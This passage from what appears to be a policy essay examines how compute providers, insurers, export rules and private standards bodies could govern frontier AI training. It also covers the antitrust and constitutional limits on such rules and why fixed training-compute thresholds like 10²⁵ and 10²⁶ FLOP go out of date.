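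A donor needs little further justification for attaching conditions to a gift if recipients can do their work without it. If one nonprofit supplied most of the computing power available to university safety researchers, they would find it much harder to avoid its view of what counts as safety. The Center is also a customer. According to an older guide, *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, Oracle's cloud business hosts the cluster, so Oracle could presumably cut off the Center and all its users at once.

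### What a compute provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They describe four roles:

- A securer protects models and data from theft, with guards, firewalls and access controls.
- A record keeper tracks who rented how many chips and for how long.
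- A verifier checks customers' identities and compares what they have declared with what the chips are doing.
- An enforcer restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

Providers already do much of the first two jobs for business reasons, although Heim and colleagues think the providers' security would fail against hackers working for a government. Verification is harder, because providers avoid looking at their customers' code and data.

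| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Who is renting |
| Number of chips rented and hours used | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and network traffic across a cluster | Yes | Whether the job looks like training or inference |
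| Activity of the chips in each server | Some providers collect it | The same, more precisely |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally no | What the model is for, and whether anyone has evaluated it |

The provider can use simple arithmetic to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, can't have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. But the customer could then take the partly trained model to a second, third and fourth provider and do the same amount of computing at each. The total would come to just over 10²⁶, and each provider would have seen only a quarter of it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information in a way that protects privacy, so that they can recognise a training run split between them.

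Telling training from other work is less certain. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year and two of them were frontier training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms. Customers could also disguise a training run to make it harder to identify, though this would usually slow the run down.

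A provider could therefore enforce a limit on the size of a run fairly well, but not a rule requiring outside evaluation, because it would have to ask the customer for a certificate and trust whoever issued it. "Confidential computing" uses protected areas of a chip to prove facts about a job without revealing its contents. It might eventually help, but providers couldn't use it this way in 2024.

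### Providers' terms and customer checks

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. They call this self-regulation, which is accurate for the provider, but a start-up halfway through a training run would be subject to rules set by another company.

Heim and colleagues are more careful about government rules. They say the US government would need new legal powers before it could use providers to halt training, and that those powers should come with an appeals process. An appeal would be just as useful to a developer that lost access to chips under a private contract. The provider may also have an interest in the outcome. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a developer with close ties might collude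 to hide a violation. A provider might also use a safety condition to slow down a rival.

The US government has tried to make some customer checks compulsory. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, relying on the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the information the companies would have had to collect, including customers' names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose work could result in training a large AI model. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

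Such checks may themselves reduce a developer's choice of providers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) responded to the proposal on behalf of cloud, hosting and data-centre companies, most of them small or medium-sized. If compliance costs drove some of them out of the AI computing market, developers would find it harder to refuse the remaining providers' private terms.

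In November 2026, suppliers and the government both tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia is a private company, but operators that want the most advanced chips have few other suppliers. Later that month, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, a large amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

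The new rule gives data centres a strong reason to disclose who their customers are. Suppliers have to ask whether those customers are based in a restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying the government will presume that suppliers know of a prohibited use. The obligation thus passes from the government to the chip supplier, then to the data centre, and then to its customers. A government could use the same chain to enforce a nonprofit's safety standard, although this rule doesn't require anybody to check whether a model is safe and isn't aimed at American developers.

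### Demands by insurers and buyers

An insurer could offer cover only to developers that have passed an outside evaluation, and a hospital could decline to buy a model that hasn't passed one. Neither would be making law, and the developer could look for another insurer or customer. It would lose that option if nearly all insurers and customers made the same demand.

For about twenty years, businesses that handle card payments have had to follow a security standard written by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies. A shop that ignores it risks charges from its bank or losing the ability to take cards. Shops agree to the standard by contract, but most have little choice because few could survive on cash alone.

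Insurers' conditions would probably bind small AI developers more than large ones. Google could pay for most accidents out of its own funds and ignore the conditions, but a start-up would have to accept them if its customers required it to carry insurance. If the law made insurance compulsory for frontier developers, the conditions would bind the large ones too. American law lets insurers cooperate more than competitors in most other industries can, as long as the states regulate them, but it doesn't protect boycotts.

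A government can also use its purchasing to make a voluntary standard hard to refuse. If federal agencies bought AI models only from developers certified by a particular nonprofit, the nonprofit would gain power over the whole industry without Congress voting on its standard. Developers could formally refuse certification, but those that depended on government contracts would lose that revenue.

### A private standard written into law

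When a legislature copies a private standard into a statute, compliance is no longer voluntary. American states and cities have long done this with codes for boilers and electrical wiring, and federal law requires agencies to use private consensus standards where practical. The practice is sensible because engineers generally know more than legislators about preventing boiler explosions. The legislature should still decide which version of the standard it is adopting.

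When a federal agency incorporates a private standard into its regulations, it can adopt only the edition it has approved, so a later edition isn't legally binding until the agency adopts it too. Nevada went further in 2009 by requiring businesses that take payment cards to comply with the current version of the card companies' security standard. The card companies' council can therefore change those businesses' legal duties by revising the standard. A nonprofit could do the same if a law on AI computing power referred to its latest threshold.

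The EU's AI Act allows a milder form of adoption. A developer that follows an official European standard, which private standards bodies draft, can be presumed to comply with the parts of the act that the standard covers. It can choose another method, but then has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough. A small company with few lawyers may find the official standard close to compulsory.

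### When a private standard breaks antitrust law

In American antitrust cases, courts are most suspicious of rules that competitors write for each other. A compute provider acting alone is usually free to choose its customers, unless it uses monopoly power to exclude rivals. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse any developer without a certain certificate, a developer they turned away might be able to sue them for a group boycott. The providers would probably reply that the certificate improved safety, and a court would have to consider how much the agreement had restricted competition.

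*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a company can use a respected safety standard against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a nonprofit, published a boiler code that most states had made law. Hydrolevel had begun to sell a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and was winning business from McDonnell & Miller, which had long dominated the market. An executive at McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the society's committee on heating boilers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then prepared the society's answer. The answer wrongly suggested that the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

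Hydrolevel sued the society, which argued that it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. But the Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, because the men had used the authority it gave them. The majority called the society "in reality an extragovernmental agency" with great power over commerce, and thought liability would encourage it to prevent such abuses. A safety nonprofit that certified AI developers would face the same risk if it let one developer's employee interpret how its standard applied to a rival.

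*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned companies' influence on the standard itself. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt with little change. One of its expert panels had approved a proposal to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of plastic tubing appealed to the board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the association's rules but hadn't broken them.

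The steel companies claimed the protection that antitrust law gives to people who petition a government, because governments would go on to adopt the code. The Supreme Court held that companies with an economic interest have no such protection when they help decide a private association's standard and the standard harms a competitor through its own effect on the market. A nonprofit that asks Congress to adopt a compute limit therefore faces less legal risk than a group of developers that agrees on the limit and persuades cloud providers to enforce it. The court was less clear about private standards written by people with nothing to sell.

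Congress reduced the risk for standards bodies in a 2004 law. A body that notifies the antitrust authorities of its work can limit the damages it owes to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a process for appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so an industry body such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI could benefit from it while its members remained exposed to triple damages.

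### The companies' request for an antitrust waiver

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law that would let rival AI developers hold certain safety conversations, as part of his plan to slow development. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said a few days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he reasoned that regulations could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

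Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", which means building defences against competitors. That description is more hostile than Ferguson's, and Ferguson was speaking only for himself.

The companies may not need a waiver just to talk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said he saw no need for one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Several antitrust experts pointed to earlier government guidance that lets competitors share information about cybersecurity. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver.

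An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than an exchange of information. In a 1978 case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Developers who jointly capped their training runs would have to explain why their agreement was different, and the best explanation, that racing makes AI more dangerous, is rather like the engineers' argument.

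Ferguson has also worried about companies that control the supply of computing power. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the larger risks lay in chips, energy and construction. A monopoly in any of these could squeeze the developers that depend on it. His concern applies to safety conditions too, since a chip supplier could impose a condition that benefits its own business and present it as a precaution.

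### How much a private body may decide

Congress can avoid most of these antitrust problems by passing a statute, but it must then decide how much power to leave in private hands. The classic example of leaving too much is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let coal producers with more than two-thirds of the tonnage, along with representatives of most miners, agree on maximum hours that would bind the rest of the industry. They could set minimum wages within a district in a similar way. The Supreme Court struck down the law's labor provisions, mainly because they gave some producers power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

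The coal industry's code was formally voluntary. A producer that accepted it got back 90% of a 15% tax on its coal, so on sales of $1 million it would pay $15,000 instead of $150,000. The court treated the difference as a penalty and said that a person who acts to avoid one "does not agree; he yields to compulsion". A government that offered frontier developers a large tax rebate for following a private compute standard could face the same criticism, although courts have since given Congress much more freedom to tax and regulate business.

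Congress tried again and put a public commission in charge. Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but the commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

The court took a similar approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise service in places such as rural areas and schools. A private nonprofit forecasts how much the programme will need each quarter, and the commission uses the forecast to set the companies' contribution. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the forecast takes effect. An appeals court had objected partly because the commission seldom, if ever, changed the nonprofit's figures substantially. The Supreme Court upheld the system 6–3 because the nonprofit was subordinate to the commission, which kept the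 final decision. The majority also found that Congress had given the commission enough guidance on what the money was for.

A private body may therefore gather evidence, calculate a compute threshold and recommend it, as long as a public agency can reject or change the recommendation. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would probably satisfy the courts, because they would report to officials who could decide whether to suspend a model. A statute that made a nonprofit's latest threshold binding without review would be much more vulnerable. The nonprofit's defenders could argue that, unlike the coal producers, it doesn't compete with the developers. But in 2022 an appeals court struck down a federal horse-racing law that let a government agency check a private authority's rules only for consistency with the statute. Congress promptly gave the agency power to change the rules. Appeals courts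 then accepted the rulemaking arrangement but disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers.

An agency with few AI specialists might approve every threshold a nonprofit sends it. That might well be lawful under the reasoning in *Consumers' Research*, even if it left voters little control.

### Constitutional challenges to compute rules

Even a rule that a public agency writes entirely by itself can fail in court. The simplest ground is that Congress never gave the agency the power to make it, and the November rule on rented chips is open to this challenge. The Commerce Department's export bureau now claims it had enough authority all along, but it concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government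 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had lobbied for Congress's remote-access bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

The bureau also claims that the ban has applied since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company fined for chips it rented out in 2024 could argue that it had no fair notice, which constitutional due process generally requires. But companies have fewer ways to challenge export rules than most other regulations, because Congress exempted decisions under the export law from ordinary judicial review. They would probably have to argue that the bureau had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

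A compute limit on American developers would need a firmer legal basis than emergency powers. Heim and colleagues note that those powers cover transactions with foreigners and depend on a declared national emergency. Another statute lets the government demand information from companies to assess American industry, but this is not the same as continuing supervision. A new act of Congress could provide the necessary authority, but several constitutional objections would remain.

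Developers could argue that a training limit restricts speech. Appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected expression, though they have allowed some regulation of what the code does. A trained model is harder to classify because it consists of numbers that no person wrote. Someone publishing an open model would have a stronger claim than a company that keeps its model private. A limit on chips is easier to defend than one that depends on the content a model may produce.

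Rules that force companies to publish their safety plans raise a different free-speech question. In 2024 an appeals court found that X, the social media company, would probably succeed in challenging parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer might make a similar argument against a law requiring it to explain which AI risks it considers serious. A requirement to report only how many operations a training run used would be easier for the state to defend, because that number is factual and reveals little opinion.

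*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) is mainly concerned with privacy. It asks who would verify how chips are used, what information they would collect and how they would protect trade secrets. It cites Apple's 2016 fight against an FBI demand to help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court settled whether the government could force Apple to help, so the case gives little guidance on whether it could force chipmakers to build in monitoring.

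In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that a hotel must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it can be penalised for refusing. A law requiring cloud companies to hand over customer records would be less likely to be struck down if it gave them the same protection.

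These constitutional limits generally apply to governments. A developer that loses its cloud account under a provider's own policy usually has no free-speech claim against the provider. But the developer may have a claim if officials coerced the provider. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, could pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. An official who threatened a cloud company into dropping an outspoken AI developer might face a similar lawsuit.

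### A test for private compute rules

Anyone judging a private rule can ask what a developer would lose by refusing it, how many adequate alternatives the developer has, and whether an independent party can overturn a decision. If refusal would end the developer's project and no alternative would be available in time, the rule is compulsory for that developer, even if a contract describes it as voluntary.

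| Rule | Cost of refusing | Alternatives | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's cluster rules | Loss of free computing | Shared academic computers or rented chips | None published |
| One cloud provider's safety terms | An interrupted training run and the cost of moving | Other providers, if they have chips to spare | Whatever the contract offers |
| The same terms at every large provider | No frontier training, for a developer that rents | Building a data centre, for the very rich | Possibly an antitrust lawsuit |
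| An insurer's safety condition | No cover, or a higher premium | Other insurers, or paying for accidents oneself | Perhaps a complaint to a state regulator |
| Customer checks under the November export rule | Loss of advanced American chips | Few comparable chips | A licence application and limited court review |
| A private standard written into law | Fines or a court order | Leaving the jurisdiction | The courts, or a campaign to change the law |

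An alternative keeps a rule voluntary only if the developer can use it soon enough. A start-up with four months' cash has to accept its present provider's terms if the three other cloud providers would each need six months to supply the chips. The same terms would be a minor inconvenience for a company with spare capacity in its own data centre.

A right of appeal makes a compulsory rule easier to justify, but the rule is still compulsory. A start-up that can contest its provider's decision before losing access to its chips still hasn't meaningfully agreed to the rule. A provider that can close down a company by enforcing a safety standard therefore needs a mandate from lawmakers as well as a fair procedure.

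## Whether experts have written good rules for compute

When lawmakers give authority to a private body, it is usually because its members know more about the subject. The compute threshold is a good test of whether such knowledge leads to good rules, because researchers promoted it, governments in Europe and the United States adopted it, and there have been several years to see its weaknesses.

### Where the numbers came from

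*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was written by 24 people from nonprofits, universities, a law firm and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted regulators to be able to tell, before training starts, which models might turn out dangerous. One option in their appendix was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can work out in advance how much compute a model will use, and anyone who can pay for a training run that large can probably pay to comply with the rules. But Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation, and wrote that it wasn't their role to determine exactly what the rules should cover. Some of them preferred to define the frontier as anything that uses more compute than the models already in use.

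Less than four months later, President Biden's executive order used the same number. It made companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It isn't clear who chose these figures. In September 2024 the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee wrote to the research organisation RAND about its part in the order. His letter is openly partisan, but it cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contains the threshold. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Neither account says whether RAND proposed the number.

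The proposed European threshold changed more. RCG's *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from a nonprofit concerned with global catastrophic risks, suggested starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, which only seven models then exceeded. National governments were considering a threshold a hundred times higher. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note dated 28 November, put it at 10²⁶ and added a separate test for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final law set the threshold at 10²⁵, for reasons that are unclear.

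Politics certainly affected the rules around the number. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate the developers of such models at all as one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the talks. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, according to Agence Europe, but the European Parliament's stricter approach seems to have prevailed.

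| Rule | Training compute | Other size test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate a smaller model of equivalent capability | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training compute must also cost more than $100 million | Vetoed by the governor |
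| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

People with access to much the same research proposed thresholds a hundredfold apart, partly because they wanted the thresholds to do different things. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ covered only the next generation of models, while 10²⁵ also covered the best models already on sale. Yet the AI Act imposes heavier duties at 10²⁵ than the executive order imposed at 10²⁶, which is hard to explain by technical evidence alone.

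### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer can estimate the size of a run by multiplying three numbers: six, the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the tokens it trains on (words and pieces of words). The six is there because, for each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

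6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the American one. Its figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for public download in 2024.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place V3 well above it.

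Regulators also have to decide which operations count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. The AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer that spent 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ on those other activities would be above the European threshold, but many published tables would show it as below. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that companies seldom disclose the totals for their commercial models, so outsiders often rely on third-party estimates.

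Even people who write about the thresholds sometimes confuse total operations with operations per second. KSL's 2024 news story *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* described the American threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, and the expert recommendations in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also defined the measure as a rate. A rule written that way would apply to nobody, because 10²⁶ operations per second is a million times the speed of a cluster that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in twelve days.

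Despite these difficulties, compute is much easier to measure than danger. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, but can test the model's abilities only after some training.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. At sixfold a year, it would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

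Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute required for a given level of performance is falling. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that it halves every eight months for language models, which is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year. Epoch's range ran from five months (about 5.3 times a year) to fourteen (about 1.8). Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year. Epoch's estimate may be too low for more recent progress, because it rests on models released up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

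| Gain per year | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP | Still above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No |

Within two years, at any of these rates, a developer could stay below the American threshold and still build a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch. Anderljung and colleagues warned about this in the appendix where they suggested 10²⁶, and proposed a formula that would automatically lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests. None of the laws in the table above uses such a formula. The executive order and the AI Act instead let officials change the number, which works only if they keep it up to date.

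Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem of catching too many models. Even a fixed threshold catches more every year, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, roughly the price of 10²⁶ FLOP, but that many had spent more than $10 million, roughly the price of 10²⁵. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A regulator with fifty staff could hardly examine 165 models as closely as it could examine five.

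LawAI, a legal research institute, calls a rule's measurable target a proxy, or stand-in, for a purpose that is harder to state or enforce. "Speed limit 55" is a proxy for "drive safely". It forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is better than the vague rule because drivers can follow it and the police can enforce it. A proxy fails when circumstances change and nobody updates the number. The officials who enforce it may also start to treat the number as the purpose.

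In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep them away from foreign weapons programmes. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that speed. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then, a buyer could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could achieve the rule's purpose. The government kept this kind of limit until 2006, by which time, according to LawAI, the controls had borne no significant relation to their purpose for almost seven years.

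Officials updated the supercomputer limit fairly often, but it still failed because they kept adjusting the number after the thing it measured had stopped mattering. This is discouraging for rules based on training compute, but it doesn't rule them out. A regulator would need to check from time to time whether training compute still predicts danger, as well as whether 10²⁵ operations is still the right threshold.

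### Hooker's critique and Heim and Koessler's defence

Sara Hooker, then head of the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. She found "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk, and called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was one of the 24 listed authors of the 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10²⁶, although the paper said being listed didn't imply agreement with all of it.

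Part of her argument is that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers can improve a finished model with fine-tuning, better prompts or access to software tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. Thresholds are even less suited to specialised models. No threshold meant for chatbots would have covered MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs. When researchers used it to look for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons.

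Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this. They defend a compute threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to test. Regulators would then use the test results to judge how dangerous those models are and decide what happens next. Since regulators can use both, Heim and Koessler think it misguided to ask whether compute thresholds or capability thresholds are better. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, though there is no agreed way to calculate it.

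Supporters outside universities replied more bluntly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told KSL that the thresholds don't capture exactly what they should, but that it is "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 1047, saw a high threshold as a way to exempt models that existing evidence showed to be safe enough.

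Heim and Koessler are more convincing on what a threshold can do, and Hooker on what happens if a legislature relies on it for more. A threshold used as a filter can tolerate false alarms, since they only lead to unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody is required to test models below the line. The AI Act partly deals with these errors by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, and by letting a developer above the line argue that its model poses none. A ban that starts at a fixed number, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, needs that number to be correct.

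### Models that think for longer

Training compute has become a weaker filter since 2024, because reasoning models can make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each question, or by making many attempts and keeping only the best. A broad threshold like the EU's counts the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses to answer questions.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a user could give a model below the threshold enough extra inference compute to match models above it. But he adds that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might be unable to use most of it well, although some newer systems have kept improving across a 10,000-fold increase.

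A regulator could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring capability roughly by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁵ on an answer scores 26 + 15 = 41. A model that took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train gets the same score if it uses 10¹⁷ on an answer. The developer knows the training compute before releasing the model, but customers help decide the inference compute and can change it from one question to the next. As Ord says, such a threshold would depend on how people use the model, which makes the rule much harder to write.

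In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty other ways to govern models in use, such as monitoring, verifying which model a company is running, and blocking certain requests. He judged that the basic technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial operation, but that none was adequate against a company that had a state's resources and was determined to cheat. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen, which is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted in 2024, but he thinks regulators also need rules for what happens after training.

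### Counting money, or counting companies

California's SB 1047 added a cost condition to the compute threshold, covering a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. This condition would have protected small developers as chips became cheaper, but it would also have exempted increasingly powerful models. If the price of compute halves every two years, a training run that cost $110 million in 2024 would cost $55 million in 2026 and fall outside the rule, though the resulting model would be just as dangerous.

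More recent laws and bills also base their rules on the developer, as Ball prefers. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would use both revenue and spending on AI. Such a rule can cover everything a company does, including experiments, models it never releases and the compute its models use to reason. The company can't avoid it by splitting one large training run into smaller ones.

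A company's size is still only a proxy for risk, and it too can become less accurate over time. A revenue test would miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, though a spending test would include it. An efficient developer could stay below both thresholds. Large companies may also spend heavily on AI that poses little danger, such as software that recommends videos. A sensible law would probably use spending to decide which companies need regular supervision, and compute or capability tests to decide which of their models need the closest attention. Most legislators can also judge an amount of money for themselves, unlike a FLOP count.

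### How dangerous a model is, and how much danger to accept

Setting a good compute threshold requires estimating how likely models above it are to cause serious harm, and deciding how much of that risk is acceptable. Researchers have a much better claim to make the estimate than to decide what risk is acceptable.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. In a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers the next year, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%,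 but more than a third of respondents put it at 10% or higher.

Nobody can yet check those forecasts, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The specialists were closer, which is some evidence that expertise helps, but they also thought it very unlikely. The institute also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the short-term results can't settle the disagreement about extinction.

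Experts agree more readily about procedures. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% thought that leading AI laboratories should closely monitor their models after release, and 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This agreement is useful, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the capabilities must be before a laboratory should pause.

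Two people who agree about a model's dangers and benefits can still disagree about whether the benefits justify the danger, or whether it is fair to expose people to that danger without their consent. Forecasting skill can't settle either question. A researcher who has studied the model for years can correct factual mistakes, but has no special standing to decide either question.

Dutch flood defences show how a country can divide this work between experts and the public. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, a committee of experts calculated how high the dikes should be and recommended protecting the most populous part of the coast against a storm expected only once in 10,000 years. Engineers could say how high a dike had to be to meet that standard and what it would cost. But the decision about whether the standard was safe enough belonged to the people who would pay for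 the dikes and live behind them, and parliament eventually wrote it into law.

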